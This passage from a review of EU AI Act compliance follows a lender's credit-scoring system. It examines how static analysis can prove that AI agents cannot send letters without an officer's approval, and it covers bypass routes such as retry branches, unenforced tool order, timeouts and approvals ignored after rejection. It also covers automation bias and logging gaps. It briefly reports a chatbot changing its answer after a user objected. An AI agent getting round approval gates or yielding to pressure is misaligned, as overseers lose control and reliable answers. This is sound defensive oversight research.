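Tao and colleagues also recorded which articles each of the 12 tools covered. Ten covered the rules on what counts as high-risk, but only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, which include the duties on data, logs and oversight. The six questionnaires that adapt their questions to earlier answers covered none of these seven articles. The researchers suggest that a few questions can sort a system into a risk category, whereas Articles 9 to 15 require evidence about data sets, logging and how an organisation works.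 Some of the tools aim only to classify risk, so the omission is a defect only if a company treats the report as an assessment of compliance, and the researchers warn of a "false sense of compliance".

They saw no tool check whether a user's answers were complete or consistent before drawing a conclusion. A code scanner has the advantage of examining part of the actual system rather than someone's description of it. But a questionnaire can at least cover the system's purpose and how people use it.

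*ComplianceAtlas* (Driouich, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that takes completed compliance questionnaires and a profile of the AI system's type, use and risk level. It doesn't take source code. Fixed rules search the answers for signs of 20 kinds of compliance gap, such as an oversight measure that a company has only partly introduced. A language model handles ambiguous answers, and a second stage recommends remedies.

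The team tested it on 41 questionnaire items from nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps. It found 86.5% of those gaps, and 80% of the gaps it reported were correct. Its F1 score, which combines these two measures on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.831. GPT-4o, a general language model working from a few examples, scored 0.533.

These results are promising, but the test was small, and 15 of its 41 items came from a single computer-vision system. The sample contained no data governance gaps, so the rules on data governance went untested. The test also measured how well the system interprets answers, not whether the answers were true. For example, its log retention rule compares the period a company states with the six-month minimum, and it was right every time. But if the lender wrote "twelve months" while its server deleted logs after thirty days, the rule would not detect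 the problem.

### Language models as code reviewers

A language model might avoid some of the problems of name matching. It could recognise `wait_for_officer` as an approval step even if the name isn't on a list, and detect that nothing calls `require_approval`. AIR Blackbox already offers an optional model that runs on the user's own computer, for what its developer calls deeper assessment.

In *AIRA*, Parris (2026) ran a small comparison of a language model and a conventional scanner. The scanner, also called AIRA, is a static analyser that looks for code that conceals its own failures. It has 15 checks and leaves two of them to human reviewers. One check looks for functions that report success after failing to save a record. Another, which matters for logging duties, looks for audit evidence that can disappear without the program stopping. Parris asked the language model, MiniMax-M2,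 to apply the same checks to code that AIRA had already scanned.

The clearest results come from three files that the model received in full, in which AIRA reported 22 failed checks. The model reported five of the same failures, all in one file, and passed the other 17 checks. On a whole project of 1,124 files, AIRA produced 3,297 findings and the model produced none, but the model's prompt was cut short and left out some of the code.

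Parris argues that language models overlook concealed failures when reviewing code, much as he believes they create them when writing it. The comparison can't establish this, because nobody independently checked which of AIRA's findings were correct. The model may have missed 17 real problems, or AIRA may have raised false alarms. Parris cautions that not every pattern AIRA flags is a defect. He also built the scanner and tested only one model.

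AIReg-Bench, a benchmark that Tao and colleagues mention, tests how well language models judge compliance from excerpts of technical documentation. Good results on it would not show that a model can find a missing approval step in code.

Chatbots' answers can also be inconsistent. In the study by Tao and colleagues, one chatbot wrongly classified an AI system as prohibited when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, but correctly classified it as high-risk when it was asked the same question running on GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its classification after the user objected. A company that used such a model to review code would need to record the exact model and prompt with each result, and repeat the review to check whether the answer changed.

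## Checking in code that an action waits for human approval

Control-flow analysis can establish that a loan officer approves the letter before it goes out, which name matching can't do. This is the strongest case for static analysis of human oversight. If the provider builds in an approval gate to help meet Article 14, the rule that no letter goes out before an officer approves it is precise enough to check.

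### Dominance

Step A dominates step B if every path from the start of the program to B passes through A. To satisfy the lender's rule, the approval must at least dominate the sending of the letter. In this version of the program, the officer approves a drafted letter:

```
 1  application = receive_application()
 2  score = model.predict(application)
 3  letter = draft_letter(application, score)
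 4  save_draft(application, letter)
 5  answer = wait_for_officer(application, score, letter)
 6  if answer is not "yes":
 7      return_to_staff(application)
 8      stop
 9  send_letter(application, letter)
10  close(application)
```

The control-flow graph has ten nodes, one for each line, and nine edges, which are the arrows between them:

```
1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → 5 → 6 → 9 → 10
                    ↓
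                    7 → 8
```

To test whether line 5 dominates line 9, the tool deletes node 5 and searches the rest of the graph from node 1. It follows every edge out of each node it reaches until it finds no new nodes. Here it reaches nodes 2, 3 and 4, then stops, because the only edge out of node 4 led to the deleted node. It never reaches node 9, so every route to the letter passes through the officer. The search visits each node and follows each edge at most once, so its running time is proportional to the number of nodes plus the number of edges.

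The tool should also search the intact graph. If it can't reach node 9 there either, the program never sends a letter and the result is true but useless.

Now suppose that the program sometimes crashes overnight. A programmer adds a retry branch after line 1 so that the program doesn't draft the same letter twice:

```
1a  if draft_exists(application):
1b      letter = load_draft(application)
1c      go to line 9
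```

Line 4 saves the draft before the officer sees it. If the program crashes while it is waiting at line 5, the next run finds the draft and sends it without approval. The tool deletes node 5 again, and this time the search reaches node 9. It reports the route 1 → 1a → 1b → 1c → 9, which the programmer can use to locate the fault. A tester would probably find this fault only by crashing the program between lines 4 and 6.

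The search over-approximates the program's behavior to get around Rice's theorem, so it can raise false alarms. For example, the tool would still report the retry route even if `draft_exists` always returned false.

### What counts as approval

Dominance shows that the program asked the officer, but not that the officer agreed. If a programmer deleted lines 6 to 8, the program would wait for an answer, ignore it and send the letter, yet line 5 would still dominate line 9. A stricter check leaves node 5 in place and deletes the edge from 6 to 9, which the program follows only after a "yes". If the search still reaches node 9, some route sends a letter without a "yes".

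In *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found this kind of fault in public workflows for n8n, a platform for connecting applications and AI models. They ran each of 59 workflows twice on the same case, once approving the action and once rejecting it. Four workflows carried out the action after the rejection. Three of those never checked the reviewer's answer before sending a customer a response, queuing a video for production or publishing a social media post. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the status to "Approved".

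All four workflows passed a check for an approval gate in the source code. The stricter search would catch the three that ignored the approver's answer, but a tool must also examine the value the program writes to catch the one that recorded the wrong status. The researchers' toolkit checks for both faults. They chose workflows whose approval paths they could interpret, so four in 59 is not an estimate of how common such faults are.

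The approval must also be for the same applicant and letter as the sending step. Suppose the program handles applications in batches. It shows the officer the first letter, waits for a "yes" and then sends all the letters in a loop. The approval dominates the sending step, but the officer has seen only one letter. The tool can detect this if it starts its search at the top of the loop, where the program takes the next application, because from there it reaches the sending step without passing an approval.

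Data-flow analysis can then check that the `application` and `letter` at line 9 are the ones the officer saw at line 5. This is easy in ten lines of code, but harder if one part of the program stores the approval in a database and another part reads it two days later. The tool must then show that the second part looks up the right application and that nothing has altered the letter in between.

Even a genuine approval of the right action can go out of date. In tests with Agno, a framework for building agents, Deng and colleagues approved bank transfers on the condition that a reserve stayed in the account. Another payment used up the reserve before the program resumed. The program still made the transfer in all four approved test cases.

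### Agents that choose their own steps

A programmer fixed the order of steps in the ten-line program, but in an AI agent, a model may choose the next step while the program runs. Suppose the lender's agent has three tools, which fetch a credit record, consult an officer and send a letter. The code around them is a short loop that gets the model's choice of tool, runs that tool and returns the result to the model.

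In the control-flow graph, the step that runs the chosen tool has an edge to every tool, so a search can still reach the tool that sends the letter after the analyser deletes the officer's approval tool. This is a real gap even if the model's written instructions require approval, because the code does not enforce the order. Developers can close it by putting the approval check inside the function that sends letters, or in the code that runs every tool. Approval then comes before the letter whatever the model chooses, and an analyser can prove this from a small piece of code.

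*NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) puts a check on every tool call. A language model translates a company's written policy into rules, and ordinary code applies them. The code relies only on tool results and the user's messages, so the model's own statement that somebody has agreed can't satisfy a check.

The rules also needed checking. Static checks against the list of tools and their inputs repaired or rejected 37% of the candidate rules for an airline's customer service and 13% of those for a retailer's. One faulty rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, which blocked the two tools that authenticate customers.

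In tests with a simulated airline, 66.3% of state-changing calls (those that alter bookings or other records) broke the policy without the checks on tool calls, and 2.6% did with them. For the retailer, the checks reduced the share from 30.8% to 6.9%. The customer gave the confirmations in these tests, whereas the lender needs one from its own officer.

### Checking workflow graphs

Many developers build agents with frameworks in which they lay out the permitted order of steps as a graph. This gives an analyser something closer to the ten-line program. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that extracts these graphs from four frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK. The tool labels each node by type, such as a tool, a model call or a human step.

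Agentproof can run the search described above. The user lists the sensitive tools, and Agentproof deletes every human node from the graph and searches from the entry point. If it can still reach a sensitive tool, it reports the route. The developers prove that if this check passes, every path in the graph to a sensitive tool goes through a human node. By default, however, Agentproof runs a much weaker check, which requires only that the graph contain at least one human node.

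The published results on missing gates come from the weaker check. The developers wrote 18 workflows of 5 to 12 nodes, some with deliberate faults. Ten had no human node, although the developers thought some of these might not need one. Five had structural defects, such as a step with no way forward. The developers do not report how well the path search detects gates that only some routes bypass. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the structural checks took about 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 nodes.

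A bigger problem is identifying which nodes are human steps. For LangGraph workflows, Agentproof looks for "human" in the node's name. It would mistake a human step named `officer_review` for a model call and raise a false alarm. A step named `humanize_letter`, in which a model makes the wording friendlier, could pass as human oversight. The proof can't catch these errors because it assumes that the labels are right. Xavier and colleagues plan to use LangGraph's own markers for where a workflow pauses, which would be more reliable.

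Agentproof also checks rules about the order of events, which the user has to state correctly. One of the developers' example rules, "Deploy approval", requires approval after each software deployment, so it would accept a program that deploys first and gets approval afterwards.

### Finding the hidden routes

The search needs a complete graph, but in agent frameworks many routes don't appear in the code as ordinary function calls. A developer may register a tool in one file and leave the framework to call it later, or one agent may hand a task to another. IAL-Scan, the analyser presented in *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026), recovers such routes to find loops in which an agent could keep calling a model or a tool with no effective limit.

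IAL-Scan first translates Python code from eight frameworks into a common list of facts, such as which code calls a model and which condition keeps a loop going. It then adds the connections that the frameworks create, including tool calls, handoffs between agents and retries after errors. It searches the resulting graph for cycles and checks whether a limit covers each one. A limit on an inner loop doesn't count if the outer loop can restart it indefinitely.

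The researchers ran IAL-Scan on 6,549 projects. The static stage produced 340 candidates, and a language model then discarded those it classified as harmless. Of the 74 that remained, human reviewers confirmed 68, a precision of 91.9%. The most common pattern, with 17 cases, was a retry without a limit. In the LiteRAG project, for example, the program requests a plan from a model and repeats the request whenever it can't parse the reply or rejects the plan.

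When the researchers removed the tool's knowledge of the frameworks, it found 61 confirmed failures instead of 68, and its false alarms rose from 6 to 215. The full version missed at least seven failures, which reviewers found by checking the output of two other AI-based methods. The total number it missed is unknown.

IAL-Scan doesn't check approvals, but an approval checker could recover routes in the same way. When IAL-Scan can't determine which function a call leads to, it marks the target as unresolved and adds no precise connection. To prove approval, a checker would instead have to treat an unresolved call as one that might send a letter. The language-model filter is also unsuitable for a proof, because it kept 68, 64 and 60 of the confirmed failures in three runs on the same 340 candidates.

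### Tying the approval to the evidence

A lender may also need to show later which letter the officer approved and what information was on the screen. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detailed approval record that the program checks immediately before any irreversible action. The record includes a snapshot of the evidence the reviewer saw, the version of the approval policy and a hash of the approved item. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the content, so it changes if the content does. The record is stored in a ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

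Only one component, the adapter, holds the password or key that the action requires. It acts only if four conditions hold:

- The steps that the program took match a route in the validated plan, and they include the approval required on that route.
- The approval belongs to the policy version and the state of the ledger that the system fixed at the start.
- The item has the same hash as the approved item or, if the reviewer edited it, as the edited version.
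- Any reused or automated approval meets extra conditions, such as proof that the original reviewer's credentials are still valid.

If a later step in the lender's program changed the interest rate in an approved letter, the hashes would differ and the adapter would refuse to send it. The retry branch would also be safe, because after a crash the adapter could send a letter with a valid approval record but not an unapproved draft. A static analyser would then have the simpler task of showing that every path to the mail service call passes through the adapter's check.

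The design also includes a validator that checks the plan before it runs. In the simplest case, it checks that every path to the action passes through the same approval step. If different branches need different approvals, such as a senior officer's for large loans, it checks that each branch has the right one. The validator correctly classified all 999 synthetic test plans, including plans with a missing approval, the wrong type of approval or an approval on only some branches. These plans contained no loops, and a developer would have to write out a retry loop as a finite series of steps before the validator could check it.

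Bindschaedler and colleagues also reconstructed approval records from 271,035 past cases of code review, translation and writing assistance. Wherever the data included the reviewed item, the recalculated hash matched. This shows that such records can be built, but the researchers have not compared the design with an approval system in live use.

One of their results concerns a rule that let short translations skip human review if they seemed low-risk. In about 63% of the additional cases that skipped review under this rule, the automatic approval differed from the decision a person had made. An automated approval can therefore meet a formal rule and still be a poor substitute for a person's decision.

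### What the proof assumes

A proof about the lender's gate covers only the routes in the analysed code. If the lender's marketing software can also send letters to applicants, or an administrator can send one from the mail service's own website, those routes are not in the graph. Giving the mail password to a single component leaves fewer such routes, but someone has to inspect the deployed system to confirm that no other component has it.

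The proof also assumes that the framework runs the graph as the developer laid it out. Deng and colleagues found that 336 of 672 approved actions in CrewAI never ran after a pause, even though the framework had recorded the approvals. CrewAI enforced all 672 rejections. In the lender's system, this fault would delay letters rather than send unapproved ones, but an analyser that relied on the graph would not detect it.

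The approval gate works only if the configuration leaves it on. Suppose the program consults the officer only if a setting called `approval_required` is true. An analyser that considers both values will report a route around the gate. If the user tells it to assume the setting is true, it will report none, but that result holds only while the setting stays on. Confirming that the live setting matches the assumption requires checking the deployed system.

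A timeout must not count as approval, but `wait_for_officer` might return "yes" if nobody responds within 48 hours, and line 5 would look the same. An analyser that has the function's code can trace every "yes" to its source and flag any that comes from a timer. If the function calls an outside approval service, the lender has to check the service's settings and documentation instead.

Finally, the approving account must belong to a person. The program can check that the account has the role of loan officer, but a script or another AI agent might be using it. The lender's access records can help establish who controls the account, but they won't show whether the officer read the application before clicking "yes".

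## Whether the person approving can oversee the system

Even a complete proof that no letter goes out without an officer's approval would not show how the officer decides. Article 14(4) sets conditions on what overseers can understand and do, and Article 26(2) on their competence, training, authority and support. Most of the evidence that these conditions are met has to come from the officers and their employer.

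### Evidence for each condition

The lender could show that an officer understands the system's capacities and limitations by testing her on them. Suppose the model was trained on very few loans to self-employed people, so its scores for them are unreliable. An officer who understands the system can name this weakness and pick out the affected applications. A manual that describes the weakness shows only that she could have read about it.

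The lender can similarly test whether officers interpret scores correctly. Suppose a score of 600 means that nine in ten past borrowers with that score repaid their loans. A short quiz would reveal whether an officer mistakenly thinks it means the applicant met 60% of the requirements.

Awareness of automation bias is harder to show. A signed form proves that somebody once told the officer about the bias, but she needs to remain aware of it as she works through a queue. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers questions for checking hiring systems against the Act. Those on automation bias mostly cover the overseer's working conditions, such as which design choices counter the bias, what information the overseer receives and whether more than one person reviews each case. Good answers describe conditions that ought to help, but the lender would still have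 to measure whether its officers catch wrong scores.

An assessor can check the power to override by approving a test application with a low score and seeing whether the right letter goes out. The recruitment questions also cover whether overseers can correct outputs outside a few predefined exceptions, and how the system logs their corrections. Six months without an override would be a warning sign, although the scores may simply have been good.

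Companies usually document competence and training with certificates and attendance lists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training that includes cases with known wrong outputs. This also produces better evidence, because the lender can record how many each officer caught. The same work treats authority partly as a question of incentives, since an officer isn't free to override the system if doing so slows her down and hurts her career. The lender's bonus rules may therefore be more informative than a job description that gives her the final say.

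Support includes time, access to the applicant's documents and a colleague to ask about difficult cases. Staff rosters and case volumes are evidence of this support. According to the IAPP practitioner, companies tend to point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. A chart may show who is responsible, but not whether that person has the training or the time.

The lender also needs to know that its officers do the checking themselves. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) cites a report by the news site 404 Media that several contractors who graded chatbot answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having an AI do the grading.

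### Ninety-six seconds per case

Suppose the lender receives 300 applications a day and has one loan officer, who works eight hours. She has 96 seconds per application if she never takes a break. In that time she has to read about the applicant's income, job and debts, consider the score, check the letter and decide. With ten officers, each application would get 16 minutes. The lender would run the same code either way, and the proof about the approval gate would be equally valid.

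An average doesn't show how the officer divides her time. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concluded from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. If the officer spends one minute on each of 250 routine applications, she has about four and a half minutes for each of the other 50. That may or may not be enough, and the Act sets no minimum time.

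The lender can also use the time a proper review takes to calculate how many officers it needs. If trials with careful officers show that a review takes ten minutes, 300 applications a day require 50 hours of work, or just over six full-time officers. A lender with one officer would then have strong evidence against its claim of effective oversight, without examining any decisions. Having enough officers wouldn't prove that oversight is effective, since they may not use the time available.

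*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that when reviewers have more work than they can handle, they keep approving cases and the institution appears to run normally. Some reviewers process cases in batches with little or no examination, while others rely on signals such as an applicant's reputation. This claim is argued rather than measured, but it could easily apply to the lender, whose officer has the score on her screen as a convenient signal.

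### When the score makes the decision

If officers follow the score nearly every time, the law may treat the score itself as the decision. The main authority is the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment. It interprets the restriction on solely automated decisions in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, not the AI Act.

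SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay debts and supplies the results to businesses. One business refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase data she considered incorrect. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

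The CJEU gave "decision" a broad meaning that can include the calculation of a score, and nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To decide whether the score affected people significantly enough, the Court relied on the German court's finding that a bank refused the loan in almost all cases if the score was too low. It held that calculating a score that plays such a determining role is itself an automated decision. Otherwise SCHUFA could avoid Article 22 by leaving the bank to approve or refuse the loan, even though the bank usually couldn't explain the score.

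Such scoring is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. The Court set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong enough. Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, points out that the Court's description of lenders drawing "strongly" on the score came from the German court.

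Suppose the software company in the running example calculates the scores on its own servers and sends them to two lenders. Officers at the first lender refuse 99 of every 100 applicants who score below 600, while officers at the second refuse 65 and approve the rest after reading the applications. The first lender's practice closely resembles the one in the judgment, so the scoring probably counts as an automated decision there. The company has a good argument that it doesn't count as one at the second lender. The scoring code is identical in both cases, and the difference appears only in the lenders' decision records.

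If a lender runs the model itself, the roles differ from those in the SCHUFA case, but the same records would help to show whether its officers make the decisions or the scores determine them. Code analysis can identify the extreme case, where no officer takes part in a decision because, for example, the program automatically sends a rejection whenever the score is below 600.

### Do people catch wrong outputs?

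In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that the policies can make faulty algorithms seem acceptable, because an agency can point to the person in charge. He proposed that agencies show in advance that using the algorithm is justified and that the planned oversight works, and then seek public approval.

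In an experiment close to the lender's situation, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues found that participants were equally likely to follow either AI. The European Commission (2025), which ran the study, reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it. The Commission had earlier stated that the overseers largely ignored the AI's advice (European Commission, 2024), so blind trust alone doesn't explain the result. The participants did not tell good advice from bad, which is an overseer's main task.

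Radiologists in another experiment relied on the machine much more. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience offered only partial protection against wrong suggestions, though the exact figures may not apply to real products because the suggestions were simulated and wrong unusually often.

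Even when people notice an error, they may not act on it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed AI assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. They disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments. They caught 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors. However, they revised their own ratings in only 21% of the cases with a planted error, compared with 17% of those without one.

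These rates also show why the number of overrides is poor evidence of good oversight. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 credit scores are wrong and that officers detect errors as well as the experts did. They would override 22 of the wrong scores and 95 of the correct ones. An inspector would find 117 overrides and might conclude that the officers were vigilant, although they had approved 28 wrong scores.

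Some of these misses would probably occur without any AI, because reviewing is hard. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials of scientific peer review. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only modestly.

The evidence for automation bias is also mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers who had no stake in the task. The studies that gave experts a realistic task from their own field found much weaker evidence or none. The lender's officers may therefore be less prone to it, since they know their work and have reason to care about it. But a quota of 300 cases a day would give them the same incentive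 to hurry that the online workers had.

A better model may not solve the problem either. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) cites a study of recruiters in which the experienced ones did worse than the inexperienced ones when they had high-quality AI, a phenomenon known as "falling asleep at the wheel".

### The Uber test vehicle

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to monitor the system and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

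The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. It determined that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, and at that point it was designed to rely on the operator to react. The operator had been streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the impact, looked up about one second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

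Uber's oversight was respectable on paper. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training and had driven the route 73 times with the system in control. Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. It could dismiss operators for using a phone while driving, and it had a camera pointed at the operator. But managers rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at hers before the crash. Uber had also removed the second operator who used to ride in each vehicle.

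The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it a typical effect of automation complacency. It listed Uber's ineffective supervision of its operators as a contributing factor. Someone reading the source code could have found the decision to withhold emergency braking and rely on the operator. Uber needed to check the camera recordings to find out whether the operator was watching the road. After the crash, Uber brought back the second operator and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

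The comparison has limits, because a loan officer doesn't have to react within a second. But in both jobs, when the system usually works, the person overseeing it has little reason to keep watching it.

### Checklists and tests

An auditor could have ticked most boxes on an oversight checklist for the Uber operator, including her training, her ability to take over and the ban on phones. The case supports Langer and colleagues' doubts about such quick checks. They add that no checklist is ever complete, because an auditor could always ask for more detail, such as the longest a person should oversee a system without a break.

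To run the empirical test described as the alternative, the lender could add 40 applications with known wrong scores to the normal queue over a month, without telling the officers which ones, and block the resulting letters. If the officers catch 20, the catch rate is 50%, which is far more informative than a training certificate. But with only 40 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 35% and 65%. A more precise estimate requires more cases, and experts have to prepare each one and agree on the correct decision.

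The lender would also have to decide how often to repeat the test. Langer and colleagues ask whether a software update or a change of staff should trigger a new one. Overseers' habits can change even without either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* cites a 2018 study by Stevenson, who found that judges in Kentucky adjusted to the recommendations of a risk-assessment tool but gradually returned to their earlier habits.

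Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, perhaps by running an empirical test when a checklist gives unclear results. This would save money, but it is risky because a checklist might have looked fine in the Uber case, and then no test would have been run. For a system that affects as many people as the lender's, it seems better to run at least a small test whatever the checklist shows, and to use the checklist for simple facts, such as whether an override button exists.

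### What the provider owes and what it leaves to the deployer

A provider could object, largely correctly, that most of this is not its responsibility. Article 14(4) requires it to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled" to understand, interpret and override the output, not to ensure that they do. If the lender assigns 300 cases a day to one officer, the provider doesn't breach Article 14 merely because she stops reading them, since it neither hires her nor sets her workload.

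However, the provider must do more than supply a working button, because the oversight it enables has to be effective. Under Article 14(2), oversight must aim to reduce the risks of both the intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. If the provider advertises that one officer can handle 300 applications a day, but properly reviewing each one on the system's screen takes ten minutes, there is a good argument that the provider has not enabled oversight for the use it is selling. The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves room for disagreement, and no court can have applied these duties to a provider yet.

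As the deployer, the lender is responsible for the officers and their workload. If the provider's instructions limit each officer to 50 cases a day, Article 26(1) requires the lender to take measures to comply. If the instructions don't mention volume, the lender has to judge for itself how many officers effective oversight needs.

Laux and Ruschemeier argue in *Automation bias in the AI Act* that this division of responsibility is lopsided, and that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. They also discuss how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce. Months after a decision, an authority could examine the provider's warnings about automation bias much more easily than the officer's state of mind at the time.

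### What the code reveals about the officer's screen

Source code can't show that an officer paid attention, but it can show that the program gives her too little to work with. Suppose this function builds the lender's review screen:

```python
def review_screen(application, score):
    show("Applicant", application.name)
    show("Score", score)
    button("Accept", accept, default=True)
    button("Override", request_override)
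```

A data-flow analyser that treats the screen as a sink can establish that neither the applicant's income and debts nor the reasons behind the score ever reach the screen. Unless another program displays this information, the officer has nothing to compare the score with, and training won't help her.

The override button also needs checking. The analyser can check whether `request_override` does anything and whether the program can still send the original letter after the officer clicks the button. If the function only emails a manager and the letter goes out anyway, the officer can't effectively override the score.

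The code can also show that disagreeing takes much more work than agreeing. "Accept" is the default, so the officer may only have to press Enter. If `request_override` opens a form that requires a 200-character explanation and a manager's password, an override could easily use up her 96 seconds. A tool can count the required fields, but a person has to judge whether they are reasonable, because the lender may have good reasons to record why an officer departed from the score. A reviewer might also find a report that ranks officers by the number of cases they close, which could discourage them from overriding.

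A missing control is stronger evidence of poor oversight than a present one is of good oversight, although it isn't conclusive if the provider's instructions have staff record overrides in another program. An explanation screen, for example, may be present without improving the officer's decisions. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. An analyser can confirm that the screen displays the main reasons for a score, but to learn whether those reasons help, the lender would have to test its officers' decisions with and without them.

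## Checking in code that the system keeps adequate logs

An investigator who wants to reconstruct a decision months after the letter has gone out depends largely on the system's log. The AI Act doesn't specify what a credit-scoring log must contain, so the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, a guide to Article 12, advises providers to work this out from their risk assessment and the system's intended purpose. Whether the log is adequate depends on five questions, some of which can be answered from source code much better than others.

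| Question | What static analysis can show | What the answer assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Does a log statement exist? | Whether the program contains one | The tool recognises the logging function |
| Does every relevant event reach it? | Whether any route through the code skips it | Someone has listed the relevant events, and the control-flow graph is complete |
| Does it record the needed fields? | Which fields the code writes | Someone has listed the needed fields |
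| Does the record last long enough? | Usually nothing from source code, but sometimes a setting in a configuration file | The live system uses that file |
| Can anyone alter the record? | Whether the program itself changes or deletes entries | Nobody can reach the stored log by another route |

A scanner that counts the share of files with logging code addresses only the existence of log statements.

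### Events that never reach the log

Suppose the provider adds a logging call to the lender's program just after the line that sends the letter:

```
 5  answer = wait_for_officer(application, score, letter)
 6  if answer is not "yes":
 7      return_to_staff(application)
 8      stop
 9  send_letter(application, letter)
10  record(applicant=application.id, score=score, time=now())
11  close(application)
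```

An analyser can look for gaps with the same kind of search it used for approvals. It deletes line 10, starts from an event that belongs in the log and checks whether it can still reach an end of the program. It can't do so from line 9, so every letter appears to get an entry. However, it can reach an end from line 5 by the route 5 → 6 → 7 → 8, which means the program records nothing when an officer refuses to approve a letter. An inspector therefore could not find out how often officers disagree with the system.

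The tool finds this gap only if the user has listed officers' answers as relevant events. *SPLASH* (2026), a paper on security flaws in generated code, points out that static rules are good at flagging dangerous code that is present, but a missing check often leaves no pattern to match. The same is true of a missing log entry. Tools don't need such a list for some general faults. *A Survey on Automated Log Analysis for Reliability Engineering* (2020) describes Errlog, whose developers found that most unreported failures appeared as generic errors, such as a failed request to the operating system. Errlog adds log statements at those points. An officer's refusal isn't an error, so Errlog's patterns would not cover it.

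The result for line 9 also depends on how the graph handles errors. Suppose the mail service sends the letter, but the connection fails before the service confirms it. The program jumps to its error-handling code and line 10 never runs. An analyser can follow such jumps if the graph includes them, but no graph includes interruptions such as power cuts. Moving line 10 above line 9 would prevent letters from going out without a log entry, but it could leave an entry for a letter that never went out. A safer program writes one entry before sending and another afterwards. An investigator who finds only the first knows to check with the mail service.

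If an AI agent chooses its own steps, a developer can put the logging call in the code that runs every tool. But when several agents contribute to a decision, no single log captures all of it, as *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) points out. An investigator then needs a common field, such as the application number, to link the entries across logs.

### Fields the log leaves out

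The lender's log stores the applicant, the score and the time. It doesn't store the officer's identity or the version of the model. If no other record contains them, an investigator can answer some questions and will never be able to answer others:

| Investigator's question | Missing field | Can the log answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| What score did this applicant get, and when? | None | Yes |
| Did an officer with authority to decide approve the letter? | Officer's identity | No |
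| Did one officer approve 300 letters that day? | Officer's identity | No |
| Did a model version that the provider later withdrew as faulty produce the score? | Model version | No |

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field, and none of the entries that bear on the rule contains that field, then the record can't show whether the system complied, however many events it holds. The verdict is "undecidable" rather than "complied" or "violated". The proof is short, because deciding a rule takes every field the rule depends on, and one of them is missing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a deep result.

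Checking which fields a system logs is a useful task for static analysis, because the code determines the fields before the system records anything. A tool can collect every field that the program's logging calls write and compare them with the fields each rule needs. For the rule that a loan officer approves every letter, it would report that the officer's identity is missing. A developer can add that field with one line of code before release, but after release nobody can reliably add it to entries the system has already written. The check is also fairly dependable, because a field that no logging call writes can't appear in the log unless the logging library adds it automatically, as some do with the server's name.

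The proposition applies to the lender's records as a whole, so another record can sometimes supply the missing information. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists version-control records separately from operational logs. If the lender's records show which model version was running at every moment, a log entry's timestamp identifies the version. This fails if two versions ran side by side, which is common while a company introduces a new one. A staff roster could identify the officer only if a single officer was on duty.

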